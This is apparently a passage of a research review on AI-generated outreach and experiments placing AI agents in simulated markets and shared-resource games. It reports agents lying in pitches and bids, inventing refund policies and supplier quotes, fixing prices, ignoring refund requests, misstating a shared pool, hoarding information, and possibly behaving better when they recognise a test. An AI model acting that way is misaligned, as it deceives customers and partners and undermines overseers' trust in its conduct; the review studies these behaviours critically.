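These records rarely separate agents that act alone from people who use AI to write. Freelancer.com can tell when a worker clicks its own writing tool, which happened for 14% of the later applications in Galdin and Silbert's data, but it can't detect text that a worker pastes in from ChatGPT. In both cases, a person may have chosen the job and submitted the application. Stenberg recognises AI-assisted reports by their length and style, which don't reveal who decided to send them. Anthropic's scanner sent its email automatically, but at the project's request. The evidence is therefore about text that takes little effort to write. Agents could increase the volume further, because a person would no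 longer need to choose each recipient.

Social platforms publish much larger numbers that are harder to interpret. In the first three months of 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, Facebook disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts, up from 1.2 billion in the previous quarter, and estimated that 5% of its monthly active accounts were fake. Removal totals include only the attempts a platform catches, so they can rise because of more abuse or better detection. A single operator with a simple program can also account for millions of removals.

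### When cheaper contact improves matching

Cheap messages also have benefits. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. An agent can compare thousands of options and approach many sellers at once, which makes searching worthwhile where people now settle for the first acceptable offer.

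Better information about what people want could also improve matching. Shahidi and colleagues cite an experiment with people who do small online tasks for pay. A language model read their descriptions of the work they liked, then ranked a large set of tasks more accurately than people ranked a smaller one. Some of the best matching methods in economic theory require each side to rank every option, and few people have the patience to do that themselves. Help with writing can also be useful. In a study cited by Cui and colleagues, an older, non-generative writing aid helped jobseekers find work without making employers less satisfied.

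Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion, and cite the surge in job applications as an example. Whether it outweighs the gain depends largely on who the extra applicants are and how well the recipient can sort them. Suppose an employer has time to read 20 applications, picked at random. If 6 of 30 applicants are excellent, the employer will find 4 of them on average. If agents bring in 30 more applicants, 9 of them excellent, the employer will find 5 on average. But if only 3 of the newcomers are excellent, the employer will find 3, even though more excellent people have applied. An employer who could reliably sort all 60 by ability would gain in both cases, so losing informative cover letters does the most harm where applications are already plentiful.

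The sender's motive also matters, and Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to inform and writing to persuade. When jobs are easy to find, workers gain from using AI to explain what kind of work suits them, because a bad match wastes their own time. But nearly everyone has a reason to look like the ideal candidate when 63 people compete for one small job.

Employers can waste applicants' time in the same way. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton describe a field experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but they made no more matches. The additional jobs came from employers who were less intent on hiring. Previously, the effort put into a post had helped jobseekers judge how serious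 the employer was. According to MIT Sloan, the AI drafts were all about the same length, and the posts that employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants. Because the employers were chosen at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT.

### How open channels close

When messages no longer help recipients judge strangers, recipients tend to rely on evidence that strangers lack. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a callback rose by 22% after Freelancer.com launched its writing tool. The score depends on past work on the site, so newcomers start at a disadvantage. It is also a poor substitute for the cover letter, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. As employers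 put more weight on experience, the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site rose from 13% to 21%.

Platforms can also ask for proof of identity. An ordinary login does little to keep agents out, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, because anyone can log in and then let an agent take over. Stronger systems try to verify that each account belongs to a different person, for example with an iris scan. Such a check would have made curl's bans harder to evade, but it would also turn away people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as an employee who has found a flaw in their own company's software.

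Fees and quotas keep out bulk senders, but they most burden people who need many attempts. Suppose employers fill 40% of jobs, roughly the rate in Galdin and Silbert's model. With 63 applicants per job, the average worker then needs nearly 160 applications to win one job, which pays about $108. At $1 per application, the fees would total more than the job pays, and an unknown worker would probably need more attempts than the average. In 2023, Freelancer.com already limited free members to six bids a month, while a subscription at $8.95 a month bought 100 bids and access to the AI writer. At the average success rate, a free member would wait more than two years for a first job.

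The most complete way to close a channel is to admit only people with an existing relationship. curl's exhausted maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Customers with paid support contracts could still get help, but a student who found a serious flaw on the first day had to wait until August to report it.

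## Simulated markets: what agents do when sales or profit is the goal

Platform records rarely show what goal a sender's software had, but in a simulated market researchers choose the goal. Some train or select agents for success at selling. Others put an already trained model in charge of a small business and tell it to make money.

### Training models to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience's approval. In the sales task, a model read the description of a real electronics product on Amazon and wrote a pitch for it. In two other tasks, it wrote a campaign statement from a candidate's biography in one and a social media post from a news article in the other. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

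GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each person read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou discarded the less popular message and trained the model to imitate the other. Their second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member would think. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on about 1,000 new items per task.

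A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and flagged the misleading ones. Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts on sales pitches and agreed with 18.

The first number in each cell is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored against its untrained version. The percentages after it are the shares of messages that were misleading before and after training.

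| | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.1; 0.91% → 1.43% | +2.4; 5.70% → 6.97% | +5.4; 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | +0.5; 0.91% → 1.27% | +3.0; 5.70% → 7.23% | +7.5; 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3; 2.28% → 2.41% | +4.2; 5.08% → 6.41% | +2.8; 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.9; 2.28% → 2.60% | +4.9; 5.08% → 6.41% | +2.4; 7.78% → 5.53% |

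Training usually made misleading messages more common, but from a low base. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60%, or up to about 3,200 more per million pitches. On social media, Llama's posts became more popular and less often false, so competition doesn't always reward disinformation. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most even though its pitches barely gained any customers.

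One of the products was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, which isn't in the product description.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is by combining results from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, do come from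 the same model and method. The "sales" are also simulated shoppers' choices between two pitches, so they don't measure how many more people would buy.

The 14.0% rise may be noise. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times, and the whole difference comes from one run. In the other two, the check flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after text feedback.

The evidence is stronger in a repeat of the experiment that gave the audience demographic profiles instead of biographies. Text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in every run. But election disinformation didn't rise on average with this audience.

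El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the later version in 520 of 925 pairs, or 56%, which is about 6 percentage points above an even split. Outright lies can explain little of this lead. Even if the 2.6% of pitches that GPT-4o flagged had all won their comparisons, they would have added only 1.3 points. Most of the gain presumably came from better wording, or from exaggeration too mild to flag. A firm could therefore run the same check on its own pitches, discard the misleading ones and keep most of the extra sales.

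Nothing in the training penalised a lie. The simulated shoppers never received the watch case, so they couldn't find out what it was made of, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou suggest that training on real people's reactions might reduce the problem, because real people can check claims elsewhere.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Changing an agent's instructions is much cheaper than retraining a model, and the agent can do it itself. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder knew its own true costs, skills and deadlines, while the client saw only what the bidders claimed. GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that compared the claims with the truth.

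In one scenario, a clothing brand wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet both limits. This design tests how agents respond to temptation, but not how often they would face it in ordinary business.

After a bidding session, an agent learned whether it had won, considered why, and rewrote its own instructions once. The table covers six models whose original instructions didn't mention deception, and each cell gives the figures before and after the rewrite.

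| Model | Bids won | Sessions with a false claim | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

The agents already lied in most sessions before they had learned from winning or losing. After learning, they won 4 to 16 times as often but made only 3–16% more false claims per session. They may have learned to lie more convincingly, or to write better bids in other ways.

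The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because, before the rewriting, the two bidders' win rates added up to at most 12%, even though the client had instructions to name a winner.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether honest strategies could compete. In a smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios, they encouraged some agents to deceive and told others not to lie, warning that "being caught will ruin your reputation". Gemini won every bid when told not to lie, while Kimi won 90% when encouraged to deceive. The researchers then tested strategies that agents had developed in one scenario in nine others. Gemini's and Qwen's deceptive strategies won every time. Qwen's honest strategy won 67% of the time, far above the 11–22% for agents that hadn't revised their instructions.

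Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers better to new situations than honesty does. But the agents advised not to lie still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session with this advice, compared with fewer than four for agents with no advice. All the agents were also explicitly allowed to misrepresent themselves, which contradicted the advice not to lie. The results therefore don't show how a truthful bidder would fare.

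The paper also calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace. A single revision by one bidder can't establish that. The threat about reputation was also empty, because the client never learned who had lied and bidders' records didn't carry over to the next contract.

### Selection without a stated goal

An agent can get worse at its work even if it isn't trying to win. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had groups of 20 agents answer arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. They didn't know how the market paid them, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

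Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

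At the start, agents got 37% of answers right and used about 310 tokens per question. They lost more than 200 units per round in either market, so a typical agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds. After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, the average answer had shrunk to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 10%. The surviving prompts in that market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

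Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change wasn't statistically significant, so the rewording of prompts doesn't explain the collapse in the market with payments. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right, but they paid more and tended to go bankrupt sooner.

The study used one model and a very artificial market where customers keep paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. But a firm that tests many outreach agents and copies whichever gets the most replies per dollar runs a similar process. An agent that researches each recipient and leaves out people unlikely to be interested might lose to one that writes to everybody, and recipients would then lose more time even though nobody had asked for that.

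### A simulated year in business

In most commercial uses, someone gives the agent a goal. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor, and Harper Jung, a doctoral student. They worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI models on business tasks. Each of 20 commercial models received $500, a small stock of snacks and drinks, and a simulated vending machine to run for a year.

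The models had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and answer complaints. In some runs a model worked alone, and in others four shared a market and could email one another. Soltes and Jung told the models to maximise profit, but neither told them to break rules nor forbade it.

Some agents refused refunds by saying that defects were normal product variation, or by inventing company policies against returns. Others agreed with competitors to fix prices. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war".

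Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate, because the agents' reasoning logs show them choosing it to raise profits. The Gazette gives examples but no rates, so it isn't clear how many of the 20 models cheated or how often.

The agents also paid $2 a day to operate and a fee for the tokens they used, so thinking cost money. According to Soltes, they went from carefully weighing refund requests to rejecting most of them, often without review. Agents in the arithmetic market became less careful too, but they didn't know about the charge, whereas these agents knew and decided to economise. A sales agent that pays for its own tokens might treat people's requests to stop writing to them the same way.

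### Cartels, broken truces and refunds

Early versions of the vending test showed more about agents' competence than about their honesty. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops. Current models usually keep the business going. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores them only on their bank balance at the end of the year. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

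In July 2026 Andon put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the Arena together. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers.

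Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reports that Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management gave every report the same reply, saying it might or might not act, and never intervened.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It also invented quotes from competing suppliers to get better prices. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

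The number of broken truces shows that Opus 5 was an unreliable partner, but it is a poor measure of harm to outsiders. Breaking a truce that keeps prices high helps customers. The agreements themselves harmed customers, and Sol made them too.

Opus 5 also set a record average balance of $11,182. Andon Labs lists that figure as the average of five runs without competitors, so the model had no truces to break, although TechRepublic attributes the record to these tactics. The record was only $245 above the average for the older Opus 4.7, much less than the uncertainty in either score. GPT-6 Astra has since averaged $15,515. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Sol won the July Arena round with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

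Opus 5 gained little by refusing refunds. Across six Arena runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won. If both received similar claims, Opus 5 saved about $108 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance.

Models have behaved very differently over the year. In February, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, Futurism reported. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* adds that Anthropic's Mythos model made a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies, which let it dictate the competitor's prices. One of Andon's founders said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which won its Arena round by charging less, was "basically clean" by comparison.

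In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier versions did. Andon found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen before, but the model also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next Claude model as a step back. Andon's explanation is that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, but find ways to avoid seeing themselves as bad.

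Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three models from September. None colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. The table compares the average balances they reached working alone with those of the two leading models from July.

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, broke truces, ignored refund requests |
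| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and undercut it, but paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

These results don't show how much agents gain by cheating, because the models also differ in business skill. GPT-5.5 beat its rivals without much misconduct, while Opus 4.8 earned less when it behaved better. A clearer test would run the same model with and without a rule against deception.

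An agent's behavior may also depend on how the business is doing. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated small companies run by agents, and many of the companies went bankrupt. The researchers argue that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available options are often harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. An outreach agent far below its monthly target might also be more likely to use a low-trust tactic than one that has already met it.

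### What carries over to email and reviews

These experiments are good evidence that a sales or profit goal can lead agents to deceive people when nothing stops them. The misconduct was mainly false claims, price-fixing and refused refunds. The experiments are weaker evidence about spam, because none gave an agent a long list of strangers and measured how many it wrote to.

Most of the simulations also don't model shared trust that deception could reduce. El and Zou's audience judges each pair of pitches as if it had never seen a false one. The client in the bidding arena doesn't become more suspicious after hiring a liar, and customers in the arithmetic market pay for every answer. In the vending test, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. The experiments therefore test the motive for damaging a channel, but they can't show the damage or whether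 agents would stop once their own sales fell. Simulations of shared resources are better suited to testing that.

The Arena is a partial exception, because competitors keep the same names for a simulated year and can remember who broke a promise. The Bay Street Triumvirate collapsed for that reason. But every run starts over, so no agent carries a bad reputation into the next.

How much this matters depends on the kind of sender. A supplier that needs repeat orders has more to lose from a lie than these agents did, but a firm that keeps replacing its domains has little more to lose unless penalties carry over to each new domain.

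Real operators can also forbid misconduct, which Soltes and Jung deliberately didn't do. TechRepublic cites a separate benchmark in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Instructions don't fully solve the problem, though, because training made some of El and Zou's models more misleading even when they were told to stay truthful.

### Do the models know it is a simulation?

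A model that believes it is playing a game may see a lie to a supplier as no worse than a bluff in poker. Some of the experiments give models reason to believe they are in a game. Agents in the July Arena knew that their rivals were AI models behind human names, and a manager who answers every complaint with the same sentence is unrealistic. In the bidding arena, Kimi defended misleading statements as "bluffing", which it called normal in competitive bargaining. Opus 5's concern about the Sherman Act suggests that it took the market to be real, since the law wouldn't apply to a game, but it may only have been playing a cautious manager.

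A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave better than it would in real use. Andon publishes its results, so newer models may have learned from their training data that the vending test is partly a test of honesty. The models that avoided collusion in September may have improved, or they may have recognised the test. Even if they did recognise it, they still deceived suppliers.

This doubt matters less for the experiments that train or select agents. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no information about the market's rules, so they couldn't adapt their behaviour to them. El and Zou's training changed how the models wrote regardless of what they believed about the audience, and real people preferred the result. The doubt is greatest for the vending tests, where agents can reason at length about their situation and choose what to do.

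Even if the simulated agents were only playing a game, a deployed sales agent sees much the same things as they do, such as names, addresses and a balance. It could mistake real customers for characters in a game and still send them real messages. Andon Labs has also started *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents compete to make a profit from real businesses.

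## Simulated shared resources: whether agents hold back

In simulations of shared resources, unlike in most of the simulated markets, overuse hurts the agents themselves. The agents draw on something that regrows, such as fish in a lake, and if together they take too much, they all earn less in later rounds.

### GovSim

The standard design is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of one model play fishers who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same mathematics for shepherds who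 share a pasture and factory owners who pollute a river.

GPT-4o, the best of the models, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in only one. The smaller models usually ruined the resource in the first month, before they could discuss it. Discussion helped the stronger models. When the researchers removed it, overuse rose by 22%.

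Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. It lengthened survival by four months on average. The prompt answered the question for the agents by telling them that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, and it gave them the sustainable amount as a number. Because the agents received both the moral perspective and the answer to the hardest calculation, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

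A single greedy agent could undo much of the cooperation. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment and got similar results. Groups of GPT-4o-mini agents lasted one month without the universalization prompt and all 12 with it. In groups of one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut back after the others objected, and the group lasted the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group lasted the year in only one run in three.

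In another version, housemates had to remove rubbish at their own expense before it made the house unlivable. This game was mathematically the same as the fishery, yet most models succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini without any hint. Trouble with arithmetic alone therefore doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini failed in the fishery.

### A reserve the agents need themselves

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents play households that produce some of their own electricity. Each night the four together need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more than they have produced, and they can draw it from a shared reserve. The reserve holds 60 kWh and, like a fish stock, regrows fastest when it is half full. An agent can also reduce its demand or contribute some of its daytime surplus. If the reserve runs out, the agents have to buy power from the grid.

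The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity service going throughout the run. They warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for the whole group, but they didn't ask the agent to preserve it. Agents could see the reserve's level and its expected regrowth. They couldn't communicate or see one another's withdrawals, and they didn't know that the run would end after 24 rounds.

Only the speed of regrowth varied in the main comparison. The table shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the half-full level.

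| Fastest regrowth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models preserved the reserve when, and only when, regrowth could cover their demand. At the slowest regrowth rate, they effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, usually between rounds 14 and 20.

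The agents could have prevented this with small cuts. At the slowest regrowth they were short by 1.83 kWh a night, less than half a kWh each and under 5% of what each one used at night. Cutting back by that much from the start would have kept the reserve about half full, apart from wear on the storage. GPT came close to holding back enough, as its requests in the first 12 rounds were only 4% above the fastest possible regrowth, compared with 11% for Grok and 48% for Gemini. But even this small excess emptied the reserve in all ten of GPT's runs, because regrowth slows down once the reserve is less than half full. The agents themselves then had to buy power from the grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

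Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the result a coordination failure, but their calculations also suggest impatience as a cause. Purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round's service 95% as much as the current round's, but at 90% they would drain it about as far as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the outcome.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish between limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth and a failure to coordinate. Letting the models reason for longer reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but didn't help GPT or Grok.

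### Larger groups and selfish users

Far more than four senders may share an inbox. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 4 to 256 agents. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write hundreds of strategies and turn them into programs. In half of the prompts, they asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "opportunistic", and in the other half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic".

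In each of 20 rounds, a program chose between restrained and intensive harvesting. It received the amount of the resource remaining and the number of others that had held back in the previous round, but not which ones. If all of them harvested intensively in the same round, the resource was gone for good.

Both the attitude in the prompt and the model clearly affected how often agents held back. Tested against every possible sequence of other players' moves, GPT's collective strategies held back 67% of the time and its selfish ones 15%. Gemini's held back 33% and 12% of the time. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well whatever the mix of collective and selfish. In groups of 64, they scored only about 50% on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best, even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well among themselves in groups of every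 size, but both models did worse in larger groups when most strategies were selfish.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who earned more. With groups of four, the outcome settled at 91% on the same scale, and 56% of users still chose the collective attitude. With groups of 64, the outcome was 15%, and only 19% chose the collective attitude.

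Small groups protect cooperation because some of them happen to contain only cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are cooperators, about one in 16 random groups of four contains only cooperators. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 quintillion. As in the arithmetic market, copying whoever earns most is enough to produce the bad result, even if nobody wants it.

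Willis and colleagues treat these results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. The outcome depends on how strongly users copy success, and the model leaves out habits and switching costs. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which looks at agents from different organisations, also warns that agents that respect a shared resource soon lose out to those that don't.

### When one agent can take everything that is left

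An agent with special power can do more damage than any single agent among equals. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents shared a pool of $120. In each round, an agent could take up to $30, and the remainder then doubled, up to $120. In the "boss" version, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. In the "king" version, the last agent could take the whole remainder. In a final version, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it.

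The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These kings gave a false figure in 94% of rounds. Most understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less. The words "king" and "peasant" might have led the models to imitate tyrants from literature, so Borah repeated the plain king version with neutral labels. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly as before.

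The kings had little to gain by taking money from the pool. Every $3 an agent took earned it $1 but reduced everybody's share of the remaining pool, including its own, by 75 cents. The taker gained 25 cents and the other three lost $2.25 between them, an externality ratio of 9 before counting the lost regrowth. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left and ended the game in the first round. The whole group earned an average of $42 in total, while each agent in the equal version earned about $258, so the king would have earned far more in the equal version.

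In a similar laboratory game that lasted only one round, human kings took $18 on average. In the first round of the simulation, GPT-4o took about the same, while Llama-3.3-70B took $60 and GPT-4o-mini took $73, even though they had 11 more rounds to play.

### Why agents take too much

An agent that can't foresee the combined effect of everyone's choices needs better information or reasoning. An agent that foresees the damage but overuses the resource anyway needs a limit, a penalty or different values. Agents that would all prefer to hold back, but can't agree on how much each should take, need a way to talk or a rule for dividing the resource.

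Poor foresight was a large part of why models failed to hold back in 2024. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a sustainable catch on their own, none did so more than 30% of the time, and scores on this test explained 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. Poor foresight is a weaker explanation for newer models. Borah tested six of them on similar skills, and all calculated regrowth almost perfectly and recognised at least 92% of the time that a sustainable strategy earns more over several rounds than taking the maximum immediately. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions but took nearly everything when it was king.

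The evidence suggests that recent models foresee the damage and take from the shared resource anyway, at least when one agent has power over the rest. A model that predicts the damage correctly when asked may not consider it unprompted. But the models' written reasoning often focused on their own payoff. In a small sample, 75% of GPT-5's reasoning was self-interested when it played king, compared with 20% when it played boss.

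An experiment without a shared resource tests more directly whether agents fail to cooperate because they are unwilling or because they are unable. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents tasks that required information from one another. Agents lost nothing by sharing it, and the researchers told them all to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini achieved about 95% of the best possible result when software answered every request, but less than 20% when software made every request and the agents only had to answer. They could do the work but withheld what others needed, and o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared almost everything.

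A small payment for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if it lacked a motive. But explicit instructions to share also raised its output by 83%, and they helped GPT-5-mini more than the payment did, so the remedies don't match the causes neatly. o3-mini's result fell from 50% of the best possible to 17% when requests were automatic, although this change should only have helped. The large number of requests may have made its agents share less.

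When equal agents that can't talk to each other overuse a shared resource, poor coordination is at least as plausible an explanation. Copies of one model tend to reason alike and so make the same choice at the same time. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. After a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people, because the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided.

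Agents that fail to coordinate can also underuse a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that all received evidence of increased capacity still left some of that capacity unused. Groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different number and fewer when all received the same one.

Trying to predict one another doesn't solve the problem either, because identical agents make the same prediction and react to it in the same way. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussion or the universalization prompt. They had each agent work out a division of the resource from facts all the agents could see, then take the share assigned to its publicly known role. The total catch was 400, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another.

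The same tendency might explain some bursts of unwanted email. If many people ask copies of one model to find a researcher who might donate, the copies may well choose the same researcher. This could be partly why Sebo received about 40 emails in a week, but nobody has tested it.

### How far a fish stock resembles trust in email

Fish stocks and trust can both regrow after overuse, but the simulated agents have much more information about their shared resource than a sales agent does. GovSim's fishers see exactly how many fish are left, learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The households in the energy experiment couldn't talk or see one another's withdrawals, but they could still see the reserve fall. Willis and colleagues found that their models' strategies depended mainly on how much of the resource remained.

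A sales agent can see its own reply rate, but not how much trust or attention recipients have left or how many other agents write to them. It usually can't contact those agents either. Restraint should therefore be harder in email than in these simulations, so the success of equal agents in Borah's game is weak evidence that sales agents would hold back.

The simulations also differ from email in who bears the losses. Agents that deplete the simulated resource suffer later themselves, whereas an email sender can move to a new domain or stop using email. Recipients, who have no equivalent in these games, lose time whatever the sender does. The congestion model showed that even senders who manage a channel perfectly for their own benefit may send more than is good for everyone.

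Other differences could make restraint easier. A recipient is a person who can object, and a model may be more considerate towards people than towards fish. Most models did better at removing rubbish than at sharing fish, so describing the same problem differently can change what they do. An agent told that each message takes up somebody's time might hold back more than one told to work through a list of prospects. Most of the 2026 experiments used small or older models, and none used the most capable models available by the end of the year, so newer models might behave differently.

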